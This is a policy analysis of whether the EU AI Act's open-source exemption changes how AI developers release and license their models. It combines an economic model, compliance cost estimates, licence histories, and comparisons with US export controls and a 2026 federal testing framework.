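p = θ(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c)α₁

The maker opens the model if p is above this threshold. The threshold rises with the revenue the maker gives up and the cost of preparing the release, and falls with the gain in reputation and the saving on running costs.

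Qiu and colleagues use the same α₁ on both sides of the equation, which assumes that the product would be equally good whether the model is open or closed. But the fine-tuner improves an open model more than a closed one, and the maker shares in the extra revenue. Subtracting (δ − c)(α₁ − α₀) from the formula, with α₁ as the performance after opening, accounts for this. The correction changes the result little for a strong model but a great deal for a weak one.

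### A weak model and a strong one

Let δ = 0.5, ε = 0.1, c = 0.01 and θ = 0.3. Opening the model to 0.3 leads the fine-tuner to improve it by 0.3 × (1 − 0.35 − 0.003)/2, or about 0.097, compared with close to zero if the model stays closed.

| | Weak model (α₀ = 0.1) | Strong model (α₀ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Final performance, closed | 0.100 | 1.000 |
| Final performance, open | 0.197 | 1.097 |
| Maker's payoff, closed, before p | 0.0490 | 0.490 |
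| Maker's payoff, open | 0.0435 | 0.109 |
| p needed to make the maker open | 0.0055 | 0.381 |
| The same as a share of the closed payoff | 11% | 78% |
| Fine-tuner's payoff, closed | 0.050 | 0.500 |
| Fine-tuner's payoff, open | 0.096 | 0.678 |

The weak model's maker earns 0.49 × 0.1 = 0.049 if it stays closed and 0.373 × 0.197 − 0.03 = 0.0435 if it opens, so any p above 0.0055 would change its decision. For the strong model, the same calculation gives 0.49 if closed and 0.109 if open, so p must exceed 0.381. The uncorrected formula, which uses the open model's α₁, would have given thresholds of 0.053 and 0.428.

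Opening the weak model nearly doubles its performance, so the maker gets a smaller share of a much larger revenue. The firms' combined payoff rises by 0.04, and the fine-tuner could compensate the maker for its loss and still keep a large gain. Opening the strong model improves its performance by only about 10%, and the maker loses far more than the fine-tuner gains.

Much of this result comes from the assumption that the cost of preparing a release is proportional to performance. That cost accounts for 0.3 of the 0.381 needed to open the strong model. If preparing a release cost nothing, a p of 0.081, or 17% of the closed payoff, would be enough. Uploading files costs little however capable the model is, so the assumption better fits a developer that tests a strong model thoroughly before release than one that doesn't.

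A stricter definition of open source also raises the required p. When θ is 0.6 instead of 0.3, the weak model's maker needs a p of 0.022, about four times as much. No p would get the strong model's maker to open that far, because it would lose money by doing so. If p were large enough to make staying closed unattractive, it would withdraw the model altogether.

These calculations hold δ at 0.5. In the paper, the firms bargain over δ after the regulator announces the rule, so the rule can change both how they divide the revenue and what the maker releases.

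### Gain, transfer and loss

Once Qiu and colleagues let the firms bargain, they find that regulation can have three kinds of effect. They mostly use Nash bargaining, in which the firms agree on the share that maximises the product of their payoffs.

A rule can make both firms better off when the model is weak. In one case, with α₀ = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and c = 0.05, the firms agree on a δ of 0.53 without a rule, the maker keeps the model closed, and each firm's payoff is about 0.048. Under a rule with θ = 0.6 and p = 0.05, they agree on a δ of 0.97 and the maker opens the model to 0.6. Final performance rises from 0.10 to 0.27, the maker's payoff to 0.0575 and the fine-tuner's to 0.109.

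The threat of a cost can make the maker richer because the firms settle δ before the maker chooses how open to be. The fine-tuner would accept a δ of 0.97 in return for an open model, but without a rule the maker could agree to that share, keep the model closed and collect 0.092. The rule reduces this to 0.042, which is less than the maker gets by opening, so the fine-tuner can rely on the maker to open. Real firms might achieve the same result without a regulator by writing the release into their contract.

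When the model is strong, a rule that gets the maker to open it transfers money to the fine-tuner. With α₀ = 1, each firm gets about 0.49 without regulation. A higher threshold, combined with a large enough p, improves the product and raises the fine-tuner's payoff, but reduces the maker's revenue. The paper's example is Meta's Llama, which other developers cheaply turned into improved models such as Vicuna and Alpaca while Meta received no licensing revenue. The example shows how openness can shift gains to others, but it isn't evidence about regulation, because Meta released the first Llama before the AI Act became law.

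If the threshold is too strict for the size of p, the maker pays p and keeps the model closed, so regulation causes a loss without improving the product. If the threshold and p are both too high, the maker withdraws. In the worked example, if the law required full openness (θ = 1) of the weak model, its maker would lose 0.04 by complying. With p at 0.03, it would stay closed and keep 0.019. With p at 0.06, it would do best to release nothing.

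Qiu and colleagues suggest scaling p to model characteristics such as starting performance. Otherwise, developers of strong models may treat p as an ordinary business expense.

### What the AI Act's exemption is worth

Under the AI Act, p is only the cost of the duties that the exemption lifts, which are to prepare two sets of documents and, for developers based outside the EU, to appoint a representative there.

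Qiu and colleagues sometimes call p a penalty and sometimes a cost of complying. The difference matters under the AI Act because its fines could far exceed the cost of complying. A closed provider can avoid a fine by doing the paperwork, so p cannot be much more than the paperwork costs.

Above the systemic-risk threshold, p is zero because the exemption no longer applies. In the game, the strongest models require the largest p, but under the Act their makers get no reward for opening them. The paper recommends the reverse, though the Act's approach makes sense if lawmakers did not want to encourage the release of the most capable models.

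The best available estimate of the cost of the paperwork comes from *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by the think tank The Future Society. It covers Parliament's draft of the Act, which was stricter than the final law. Technical documentation would cost €20,000 to €30,000, and a quality management system about €330,000. With internal and external testing, the total came to 1.34% of the €61 million needed to develop a model with 10^24 operations.

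The exemption does not affect most of these costs. The final Act does not require a quality management system for general-purpose models, and it requires risk evaluations only for those with systemic risk. The documentation figure is the closest to p, but it comes from the Commission's 2021 estimate for high-risk systems and excludes the costs of informing downstream providers and appointing an EU representative. The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules, so it had a reason to want low estimates, but some of its assumptions, such as paying testers San Francisco salaries, would raise them.

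*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of how companies might get around the AI Act, cites higher estimates of up to €400,000 and up to 17% of development costs. These are upper limits for complying with the Act as a whole, and compliance costs much more for a high-risk system than for an ordinary general-purpose model.

Suppose Heron's developer is deciding whether to publish the model. The Future Society assumes that computing costs rise in proportion to training operations and that staff costs stay the same. On those assumptions, a model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations needs an investment of about €119 million. Documentation costing €30,000 would be less than 0.03% of that.

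The worked example allows a more direct test, because it expresses the required p as a share of what the developer would earn by keeping the model closed. An exemption that saves €30,000 changes the decision only if the developer expects to earn less than about €270,000 from keeping a weak model closed, or less than about €39,000 for a strong one. With a saving of €400,000, these limits rise to about €3.6 million and €515,000. A company that has invested €119 million in a model presumably hopes to earn much more than either amount.

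The percentages depend on parameters chosen for illustration, so these limits are only rough. But the true shares would have to be far smaller before €30,000 mattered to a company like Heron's. An exemption worth that amount can only change a decision that was already close. It could be worth more to a developer that does not want to keep training records the AI Office could demand, but none of the estimates includes that benefit.

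### One scale for several conditions

In the game, openness is a single number, and a model that is open enough gets the exemption. The AI Act instead sets separate conditions, so a model like BLOOM can be more open than most and still risk not qualifying because of its licence.

The single scale also combines changes that cost very different amounts. A company like Moonshot, which publishes its weights under a restrictive licence, has already paid most of the cost of a release. To meet the licence condition, it only has to delete a few clauses and give up the income they protect. That income may be large for Moonshot, but another company's clauses may bring in nothing. An exemption too small to persuade a closed developer to publish its weights could therefore still persuade an open-weight developer to change its licence.

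In another respect, the game underestimates the cost of qualifying. In the game, a maker that opens its model to 0.3 keeps 70% of its share of the revenue. To qualify under the AI Act, it would have to stop charging for the model and earn money from optional extras or other products.

Those other products are a common reason for releasing a model. In *From OSS to Open Source AI* (2026), an interview study, one participant says that start-ups rarely open their models because access to the model is their main product, while big companies have other services to sell. The game has no term for income from those services, so ε would have to cover it as well as reputation. In the worked example, doubling ε to 0.2 would be enough for the weak model's maker to open its model without any regulation.

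The benefits of openness can also come later. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, fitted an economic model to data from Hugging Face and the documentation of AI models. They preliminarily estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. They conclude that companies open their models mainly to improve their next version by learning from what other developers build. The estimate depends on how they calibrated the cost of openness, which they could not observe directly. If they are right, the game of Qiu and colleagues, which ends after one release, leaves out the main motive for openness.

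### Rivals

The game has only one maker. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a rival, which changes the effects of openness. According to Qiu and colleagues, a 2024 version of that work showed that partial openness can leave the maker, the fine-tuners and consumers all worse off than a closed model would. Firms that adapt a partly open model early may hold back their fine-tuning to stay ahead of firms that come later, so the products are worse.

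In the current version, the maker sets a price as well as a level of openness, and in a second period a rival offers a cheap alternative. Openness helps the fine-tuner adapt the first model, but what the maker publishes also makes it easier to switch to the rival's. On the other hand, a fine-tuner that has worked with one model becomes better at adapting that model. The maker keeps its customer if

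k × Q ≥ η

where Q is the fine-tuner's effort in the first period, k is how much that experience lowers later costs, and η is the openness of the first model.

If k is low, the maker does not try to keep the fine-tuner as a customer, so it opens the model fully and charges a high price while it can. If k is somewhat higher, it keeps the high price but restricts openness to make switching harder. If k is higher still, it cuts the price and opens the model more, though not completely. The extra use gives the fine-tuner enough experience with the model to stay, so a partly open model can hold off a competitor.

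Xu and colleagues then suppose that a regulator makes full openness compulsory. A maker that was charging a high price and restricting openness can no longer restrict it, and total welfare rises. But a maker that had cut its price to keep the customer loses the customer anyway, so it raises the price. The fine-tuner may then invest less in the first period, and total welfare can fall. The researchers call this the "openness trap".

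In the paper's example, the trap occurs only over a narrow range of k. With the values used there, k can range from 0 to about 0.267, and compulsory openness lowers welfare only when k is above about 0.257. It lowers welfare by about 3% at k = 0.26 but raises it by about 6% at k = 0.25.

The AI Act's exemption does not make openness compulsory, because a developer can keep its model closed and do the paperwork. The trap would matter more if lawmakers made p large enough to force developers to open strong models, because those developers could respond by raising prices.

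Rivals also affect what a maker can earn by staying closed. If free models were as good as paid ones and as easy to use, that income would shrink, and a smaller p would be enough to make the maker release its weights. That income hasn't disappeared so far. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), which also covers the release of Kimi K3, finds that open models match closed ones on several valuable tasks at much lower prices, yet many users still pay several times as much for closed ones. Switching is costly, and some customers want a supplier they can hold to account.

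### Misuse

Neither game includes people harmed by a model. In the case where both firms gain from regulation, final performance rises from 0.10 to 0.27, and this counts as a benefit in the equations whether the fine-tuner uses the model to read X-rays or to write fraudulent emails. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator would have to consider the safety risks of better performance. Including those risks would reduce the social value of opening a model, and for a dangerous enough model the best p would be zero.

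*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) examines safety in a similar game between the maker of a general-purpose model and the firms that adapt it. Laufer explains in Fast Company Middle East that if only the downstream company has to meet a safety standard, the maker may do less because it expects that company to do the rest. The product may then be no safer, even though the downstream company does more work. The AI Act's exemption carries a similar risk, since a company that builds a high-risk system on an open model keeps its own duties while the model's maker no longer has to document its tests.

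## How have companies responded to the exemptions?

Companies publish their licences but rarely explain them. Since 2024, Meta and the Chinese company Tencent have written licences that exclude European users, while other developers have made their terms more permissive or more restrictive. Nobody has yet shown that an exemption caused any of these changes. The best-known claim that an exemption influenced a company is about the label Meta gave its Llama models.

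### Meta and the term "open source"

The Decoder's *Meta accused of "open washing" AI models, clashing with open-source purists* reports that critics suspected Meta of wanting to exploit the AI Act's exceptions for open-source models. This was in 2024, when the OSI was still drafting its definition of open source AI. The Decoder does not name these critics, and the people it does name, citing a report in The Economist, made narrower points. Stefano Maffulli of the OSI accused Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, of "bullying the industry" over the definition. Kai Zenner, a policy adviser at the European Parliament, noted that the Act defines open-source AI inconsistently.

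Willison (2025), in *Maybe Meta's Llama claims to be open source*, looked for Meta's motive in the text of the Act. The Act describes what a free and open-source licence must allow, but it neither lists approved licences nor refers to the OSI's definition, so a company could hope to qualify with a licence that the OSI would reject. Willison, who is not a lawyer, found it credible that this was part of the reason Meta used the term "open source". But the text shows only that Meta had this opportunity, not what its managers were thinking.

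The timing counts against the theory. Willison added a correction from the software analyst Steve O'Grady, who pointed out that Meta was already misusing the term "open source" in 2017, with a custom licence for its programming library React. Meta called Llama 2 open source in July 2023, before the EU had agreed on any exemption for general-purpose models. Parliament's negotiating text from June 2023 would have given open foundation models no relief. The Act may have given Meta a reason to keep using the term and to lobby over its meaning. Maris's story of a "big tech company" that offered lawmakers its own definition would be consistent with this, but Maris did not name the company.

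In its defence, Meta disputed the definition of open source rather than the exemption. It objected to a yes-or-no test and argued that language models are so costly and complex that developers should choose their own degree of openness. It also said that few models met the OSI's definition and that none of those was state of the art.

The label could not have qualified Meta for the exemption, because the Commission looks at what a licence permits. Llama's licence does not qualify because the largest companies need separate permission. Before the Guidelines came out, Meta could have argued that Recital 102 does not mention limits of this kind. But the Commission published the Guidelines on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began to apply, so Meta could never use that argument against a duty in force.

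When Meta released Muse Spark Open in October 2026, it called the model "open-weight" rather than "open source" and did not mention the AI Act in its announcement. If the old label had a legal purpose, the Guidelines could explain the change, but years of complaints from the OSI could explain it equally well.

### Licences that keep the EU out

Other licence terms are a clearer response to European law, though not to the exemptions. The acceptable use policy that accompanies Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) denies anyone who lives in the EU, and any company with its main place of business there, the rights to the models that process images. The text-only models are not restricted in this way. Every Llama 4 model processes images, so the exclusion covers the whole family. A licence guide on aifoss.dev therefore lists Llama 3.3 as usable in the EU and Llama 4 as unusable.

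Tencent went further with its Hunyuan models, whose licence forbids use in the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea.

In July 2024, Meta said it would hold back its image-processing models because European regulation was too unpredictable. Its immediate concern was data-protection law, which limits how it can train models on Europeans' posts. The AI Act's exemption could not have resolved this concern, because an open licence does not exempt a company from data-protection law.

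Tencent's licence gives no reason for excluding the three jurisdictions. The AI Act alone cannot explain the choice, since the United Kingdom is excluded and has no equivalent law. All three have strict data-protection rules, so Tencent may have had the same concern as Meta, but this is a guess.

A developer that excludes the EU can also pass its duties under the AI Act to someone else. Suppose a model's licence excludes the EU, and a Canadian company builds the model into a travel app and sells the app in Portugal. Under paragraph 58 of the Guidelines, the model reaches the EU market when the app does, and its developer would normally count as the provider, even if it had never dealt with anyone in Europe. But under paragraph 59, the European Commission treats the Canadian company as the provider if the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use of the model in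 the EU, including in products meant for sale there.

The Canadian company would then have to document how someone else trained Heron and summarise training data it has probably never seen. It could not claim the open-source exemption, because a licence that excludes a region is not free and open-source. It would also be breaking Heron's licence. A careful company would choose another model, so the exclusion would work well for Heron's developer. But if a company used Heron through carelessness, it would take on duties that only the developer has the information to fulfil.

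Meta's exclusion may not be broad enough to have this effect. Whether it applies depends on where the licence holder is based, and it makes an exception for people who use a finished product. The licence therefore allows an American company to build Llama 4 into an app and sell the app to customers in Portugal. Since Meta has not excluded all use in the EU, the Commission could still treat Meta as the provider. Tencent's ban on any use outside the territory its licence covers is closer to what paragraph 59 requires.

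It is also uncertain whether a licence clause is enough when anyone can download the model. Paragraph 58 is about models that a developer first supplies outside the EU. Elsewhere, the Commission counts uploading a model to a public repository for download in the EU as placing it on the market. People in the EU can download files from a public repository whatever the licence says, unless the developer or the host blocks them.

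Meta has released at least one closed model in the EU. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) names Meta's Irish subsidiary as the provider of Muse Spark and gives 8 April 2026 as the date the model entered the EU market. Meta was therefore willing to do at least some of the paperwork the Act requires for a model that could not qualify for an exemption.

Scholars expect some firms to follow the wording of an exemption while defeating its purpose, but *Red Teaming AI Policy* found few documented cases of this in 2025.

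### New releases and changing licences

OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0 three days after the duties for general-purpose models began to apply, but it had made the decision much earlier. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, that OpenAI needed a different open-source strategy, and the company announced its plan for an open-weight model in March. OpenAI also sells closed models in Europe, so it needs staff who can write the documentation anyway.

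Google switched Gemma to Apache 2.0 in April 2026. Intelligibberish (2026), a technology newsletter, writes that the custom terms of earlier Gemma versions had made companies' lawyers nervous, which would have been a reason to drop those terms even without the AI Act.

According to OpenMDW (2026), Nvidia announced in May 2026 that it would use version 1.1 of the OpenMDW licence for future releases in four model families, including its Nemotron language models. The Linux Foundation introduced OpenMDW in 2025 as a single permissive licence, written specifically for models, that covers weights, code, documentation and data. By the end of August, 12 groups of publishers had released 48 models or sets of models under it, very few compared with the millions of models on Hugging Face.

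Mistral and Moonshot instead added terms to the licences of their largest models that disqualify them from the exemption, after the Commission had explained which terms would do so. Mistral still uses Apache 2.0 for some small models. The news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source* lists one from about the start of December 2026, Clipstral, which has 1.24 billion parameters and matches images, video and text for search. Clipstral does not generate content, so by the Commission's rough test it is not a general-purpose model, and the duties for such models do not apply to it even without the exemption.

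The table shows the direction in which seven developers have moved.

| Developer | Earlier terms | Recent terms | Closer to the exemption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Use restrictions (V3) | MIT (R1, January 2025) | Yes |
| OpenAI | Closed models only, for several years | Apache 2.0 (gpt-oss, August 2025) | Yes |
| Google | Own terms (Gemma 3) | Apache 2.0 (Gemma 4, April 2026) | Yes |
| Nvidia | Own licence | OpenMDW 1.1 (announced May 2026) | Probably |
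| Moonshot | Large products must display the name (Kimi K2) | Large hosts need an agreement (Kimi K3, July 2026) | No |
| Mistral | Apache 2.0 (Large 3) | Hosts need a separate licence (Large 4, October 2026) | No |
| Meta | Llama licence | Apache 2.0, own licence or closed, depending on the model | Mixed |

DeepSeek and OpenAI made their decisions before the Guidelines existed. Only Google and Nvidia moved towards the exemption after the Commission had spelled out its conditions, and both have other reasons for wanting a simple licence.

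Mistral and Moonshot may have given up very little by restricting their licences. If Mistral Medium 3.5 uses all of its 128 billion parameters for every token, its training compute would pass 10^25 operations after about 13 trillion tokens, according to the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D. Above that threshold, Mistral would have had no exemption to lose.

### Meta's turn to closed models, and partly back

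Meta has changed course more often than the others. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark without publishing the weights. Fortune (2026) contrasted the model with the earlier Llama models, which anyone could download and modify, and noted that few people would be able to use Muse Spark outside Meta's own products.

In August Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model derived from Muse Spark, under Apache 2.0, and promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. It released version 1.3 on 2 September, but *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta had not decided whether to publish that version's weights. On 15 October Meta released the weights of version 1.2, as promised. *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (PyTorch, 2026) confirms that this is the model Meta calls Muse Spark Open.

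Kitson says Meta released Muse Spark Open "to take advantage of exemptions" in the AI Act, but cites no statement or document from the company. The model's licence probably does not qualify for the exemptions, and the model may also be too large. It uses 42 billion of its 816 billion parameters for each token, so training it on more than about 40 trillion tokens would have taken over 10^25 operations.

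Muse Glimmer fits the theory better. It has a qualifying licence and is small enough that Meta could have trained it on more than 50 trillion tokens before reaching the threshold. If Meta wanted the exemption for any of its recent models, this would be the one. But a company that only wanted to protect its income from its larger models would also choose to give away its smallest.

Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, gave other reasons for the company's choices. According to Kitson, Wang said that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons, but wants to continue offering good open alternatives. He also wants the centre of open AI development to stay in the United States. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* attributes the return to open weights to customers, who faced higher costs for running AI and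 wanted more control over their models.

The exemption should not affect Meta's decision about whether to publish the weights of version 1.3. Wang compared the model's abilities with those of the leading closed models, and Constantin notes that a model at that level is likely to fall in the systemic-risk category. In that case, publishing the weights would save Meta no paperwork in the EU.

Meta would presumably welcome fewer duties, since it refused to sign the EU's code of practice, which providers of general-purpose models can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the Act. But a company's dislike of a law is weak evidence that it planned a particular release around an exemption.

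### Counting licences

If developers were generally changing their licences to qualify, the change might show up on Hugging Face. RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face* (2026) counted the licences of about 2.9 million models in May 2026. The table compares its results with those of McDuff and colleagues from 2025. The last row is the product of the two rows above it.

| | McDuff and colleagues, 2025 | RedMonk, May 2026 |
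|---|---|---|
| Models examined | 1.7 million | About 2.9 million |
| Share with any licence | 38% | Just over 30% |
| Share of licensed models with an open-source licence | 61.5% | Over two thirds |
| Share of all models with an open-source licence | About 23% | A little over 20% |

Open-source licences became more common among licensed models, but slightly less common among all models because the share with no licence grew. The two counts may also classify some licences differently. The Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* reported a third figure for the share of models with no licence, about half. These figures do not show a clear move towards the exemption.

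Licence labels are not always right. RedMonk found models labelled with an Apache licence that were trained using Llama, although people cannot grant rights to Llama that they do not have. Hugging Face usually files Moonshot's and Mistral's modified MIT licences under "Other", which keeps them out of the open-source total, but RedMonk could not rule out exceptions.

A bigger problem is that these counts give a student's experiment the same weight as Muse Spark Open. Most models on the site are modifications of other models, and few of the people who made them have any duties under the AI Act. One company's choice of licence can also change the total, because people who modify a model often keep its licence. Alibaba released its Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0, and the Open Source Initiative found that about 2.5% of all models on the site were built on Qwen, the most common starting point.

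Counting only the best-known models avoids this problem, but the sample is very small. Mozilla examined sixteen notable releases, most of them from a handful of companies, so if two of those companies changed their minds, the result would look like a trend.

### Other reasons to publish weights

Companies have other reasons to release model weights, and these involve much more money than the exemption does. One is to get other developers to depend on a company's technology. *The Open-Weight AI War* (2026) argues that Meta needed Llama to be open enough for the rest of the market to build around its formats and tools. The Llama licence is consistent with this, since it requires products to display "Built with Llama". The same motive would explain why Meta called Llama "open source", a term programmers like.

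Companies also publish weights to take customers from rivals. Mozilla estimates that open models account for roughly a third of AI use but only 4% of revenue, so closed models bring in about 12 times as much for the same amount of use. A company that is behind the leaders has less of this revenue to lose, and it can hurt them by offering a nearly as good model at a much lower price. In August 2026, DeepSeek's models overtook Google's in weekly requests on the marketplace OpenRouter, where Google had led for 51 weeks.

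National policy matters most in China. According to UC Today's summary of Mozilla's report, a directive from China's State Council explicitly promotes open-weight releases, both to spread Chinese models abroad and to reduce dependence on American ones. Chinese developers would have these reasons to publish their weights even without the EU's AI Act. In February 2026, Alibaba's Qwen overtook Llama as the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, with 942 million downloads against 476 million. Hugging Face (2026) puts the Chinese share of downloads over the past year at 41%.

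Some companies make money from the hardware people use to run models. Nvidia sells chips, and Alibaba rents out computers in its cloud. Releasing a free model that runs well on their equipment attracts customers, and a permissive licence attracts more.

The exemption is most likely to matter to small developers outside the EU, which would otherwise have to appoint a representative there. Intelligibberish describes a San Francisco laboratory with 30 staff that trained a model with 400 billion parameters for $20 million and released it for free. Even for a developer this small, documentation costing €30,000 would be less than 0.2% of the training budget. The highest estimate of compliance costs, €400,000, would be a little over 2%, which might be significant for a small company.

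### How to test for an effect

To find out whether the exemption affects developers' releases, a researcher would need to estimate what developers would have done without it. The AI Act's thresholds provide possible comparison groups. Models trained with between 10^23 and 10^25 operations can benefit from the exemption, while smaller models mostly have no duties to be exempted from and larger ones mostly cannot be exempt.

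Suppose the share of new models with published weights and a qualifying licence rose from 30% to 42% in the middle group after the duties began, and from 35% to 44% among smaller models. The middle group gained 12 percentage points and the smaller models 9, so the estimated effect of the exemption would be 3 points. This method, called difference in differences, assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the exemption. A researcher could check this by comparing how the two groups' shares changed in earlier years.

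The researcher would have to count closed models as well as open ones. A study of open models alone would detect only changes of licence and would miss any developer that published its weights because of the exemption. The researcher would also need each model's training compute, which many developers do not disclose, and the middle group may contain too few models to detect an effect of 3 points.

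Another approach is to compare how often open and closed models fall just below 10^25 operations of training compute. Open developers have an extra reason to stay under that threshold, so their models should cluster there more than closed ones do. But the Commission accepts compute estimates that are up to 30% off, which would make the pattern harder to see.

The dates on which the rules took effect are of limited use for judging how companies responded to the exemptions. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but developers had known about them for a year and could have adjusted early. Companies also had a reason to release any model, open or closed, before that day, because doing so gave them two more years to comply. And the Commission could not yet fine anyone, so a developer that was willing to ignore the duties gained nothing from an exemption.

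On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine, which made the exemption more valuable to developers that had not done the paperwork. Four months of releases are too few to judge the effect, and other events around the same time could also explain any rise in open releases that autumn. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, Meta returned to open weights in August, and, according to Mozilla, politicians in Washington debated a ban on open weights and decided against it.

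A third date, 2 August 2027, may be more informative. Models on the market before August 2025 have to comply by then. Some of their developers have already published the weights under licences that do not qualify, and could avoid the documentation by switching to a licence like Apache 2.0, without training or releasing anything new. If several developers switched in the months before the deadline but left their newer models above 10^25 operations under the old terms, competition or national policy would be hard to accept as the explanation.

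## How do US rules treat open weights?

US law has no counterpart to the AI Act's licence test. Where federal rules are lighter for open-weight models, they are lighter because the weights are public, and the licence terms matter little. The government has long treated exports this way, and in August 2026 the White House reportedly took the same approach to safety testing. California and New York have passed laws on the most advanced models that do not relax their requirements for open releases.

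### Publication and export controls

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations restrict the export of certain goods, software and technical information. A company that wants to export something first checks whether the regulations apply to it. If they do, the company looks the item up on a control list to find out whether it needs an export licence, meaning the government's permission, for that country and customer. The regulations don't apply to published software and technology, apart from some encryption software and gun files, so the company doesn't have to consult the list or apply for a licence.

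Whether a work counts as published depends on whether the public can get it and pass it on. Heron would therefore still count as published if its licence banned military use, but probably not if it banned sharing copies.

The practical reason for the rule is that foreigners can get a published work as easily as Americans can, so controlling further exports would achieve little. But this only explains why the government doesn't restrict a work after publication. Officials could still try to stop the author from publishing it, but for most software they have chosen not to.

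### The diffusion rule of January 2025

In 2024, the Biden administration considered restricting open weights and decided there was no need to at that point (O'Brien, 2024, *White House says there's no need to restrict 'open source' AI*). The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, recommended that the government first collect evidence on the risks, including by standardising audits of AI models and, if appropriate, making those audits compulsory.

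In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the diffusion rule. Most of it concerned exports of AI chips, but it also added the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations to the control list. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to most foreign recipients. The rule made an exception for companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied countries.

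The rule did not cover open-weight models because their weights were published. The Commerce Department reasoned that, for the time being, the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish weights outweighed the risks. The rule also left out closed models that were less powerful than the best open-weight model, since restricting a model does little when anyone can download a better one. Each advance in open models would therefore have reduced the number of closed models the rule controlled.

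Under the rule, a company could have needed permission to send its weights to one customer in Vietnam, but not to publish them online for everyone. Few companies would have published a valuable model just to avoid an export licence, because they would have lost most of the income from it. The more serious weakness was that the rule did not stop a developer that wanted to publish anyway, however dangerous the model.

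No company had to comply with the diffusion rule's controls on model weights. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to begin, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it.

### The August 2026 testing framework

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that asked officials to design a voluntary scheme for testing the most capable AI models before release. On 4 August the White House presented the scheme to staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. The White House did not publish the text, so accounts of it come mainly from people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

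According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. A developer can submit such a model for a 30-day government review before release. During the review, the model is kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and even the developer's employees have limited access. Officials from several parts of the administration take part, and they want models that are nearly ready for release.

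The tests mainly measure hacking ability. Drawing on US media, China's state news agency Xinhua describes the covered models in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) as closed US models whose benchmark results show the most advanced cybersecurity and attack abilities. According to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), the benchmarks may be classified, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered. A developer might therefore be unable to tell whether its own model is covered. Xinhua expects OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models to be covered.

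*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who said the White House's AI vetting plan would not apply to open-source or open-weight models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes a narrower exemption, for open-weight models made by US companies. The difference has little practical effect, because the scheme is voluntary and Chinese developers were unlikely to take part. Axios adds that the policy's text expressly rules out reading it as restricting open models after their release. None of these reports mentions a licence test, so Google's Gemma 4 and Meta's Muse Spark Open would apparently be treated the same despite their different terms.

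### Why leave open models out?

The White House did not publish its reasons with the exemption, but outsiders have suggested several. Dahlkamp and colleagues describe an administration trying to limit security risks without regulating so heavily that the United States loses the technology race to China. They also note that open models do not yet match the best US closed ones. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the administration may want more American open models after a commotion over Chinese ones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the administration seemed to fear an oligopoly of closed AI companies more than Chinese competition.

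The best argument for the exemption is probably that open models are less capable than the leading closed ones. If they stay several months behind, the government will usually have had a chance to test a closed model with similar abilities before an open one appears, so it will know roughly what to expect. But it will know less about what people can do with those abilities once they have removed the safeguards. A review before release is also more useful for an open model, because publication can't be undone.

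Open-weight developers disagree about whether the exemption helps them. According to Nolan, some people expect it to help companies trying to catch up, because they face fewer obstacles. Others worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. Even companies that work with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model. A bank choosing between two suppliers might value a government review more than the 30 days it takes, in which case an exemption from the voluntary test would be a disadvantage.

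Two critics told Axios that the framework could help China. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser in the Biden White House, thought it might give Chinese open-source companies a "boost", and Chan pointed out that many of the best open models are Chinese. But including open models would not have made Moonshot submit Kimi K3, and it could have delayed only the American open models that compete with it. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models. Chinese models still have an advantage over US closed models, which may reach customers a month later because of the review.

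Most of the criticism was about secrecy. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) that there might be good reasons to classify the tests but none to hide how the programme works. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter federal rules, made a similar complaint. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who objects to the burden on companies, told Nolan that the scheme was becoming a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan has co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would have a civilian agency oversee frontier AI.

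Secrecy is a particular problem for open-weight developers. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that they were largely left out of the preview. A small company planning to publish a strong model cannot read the definition of the exemption it would rely on, or find out what would end that exemption.

### What has happened since

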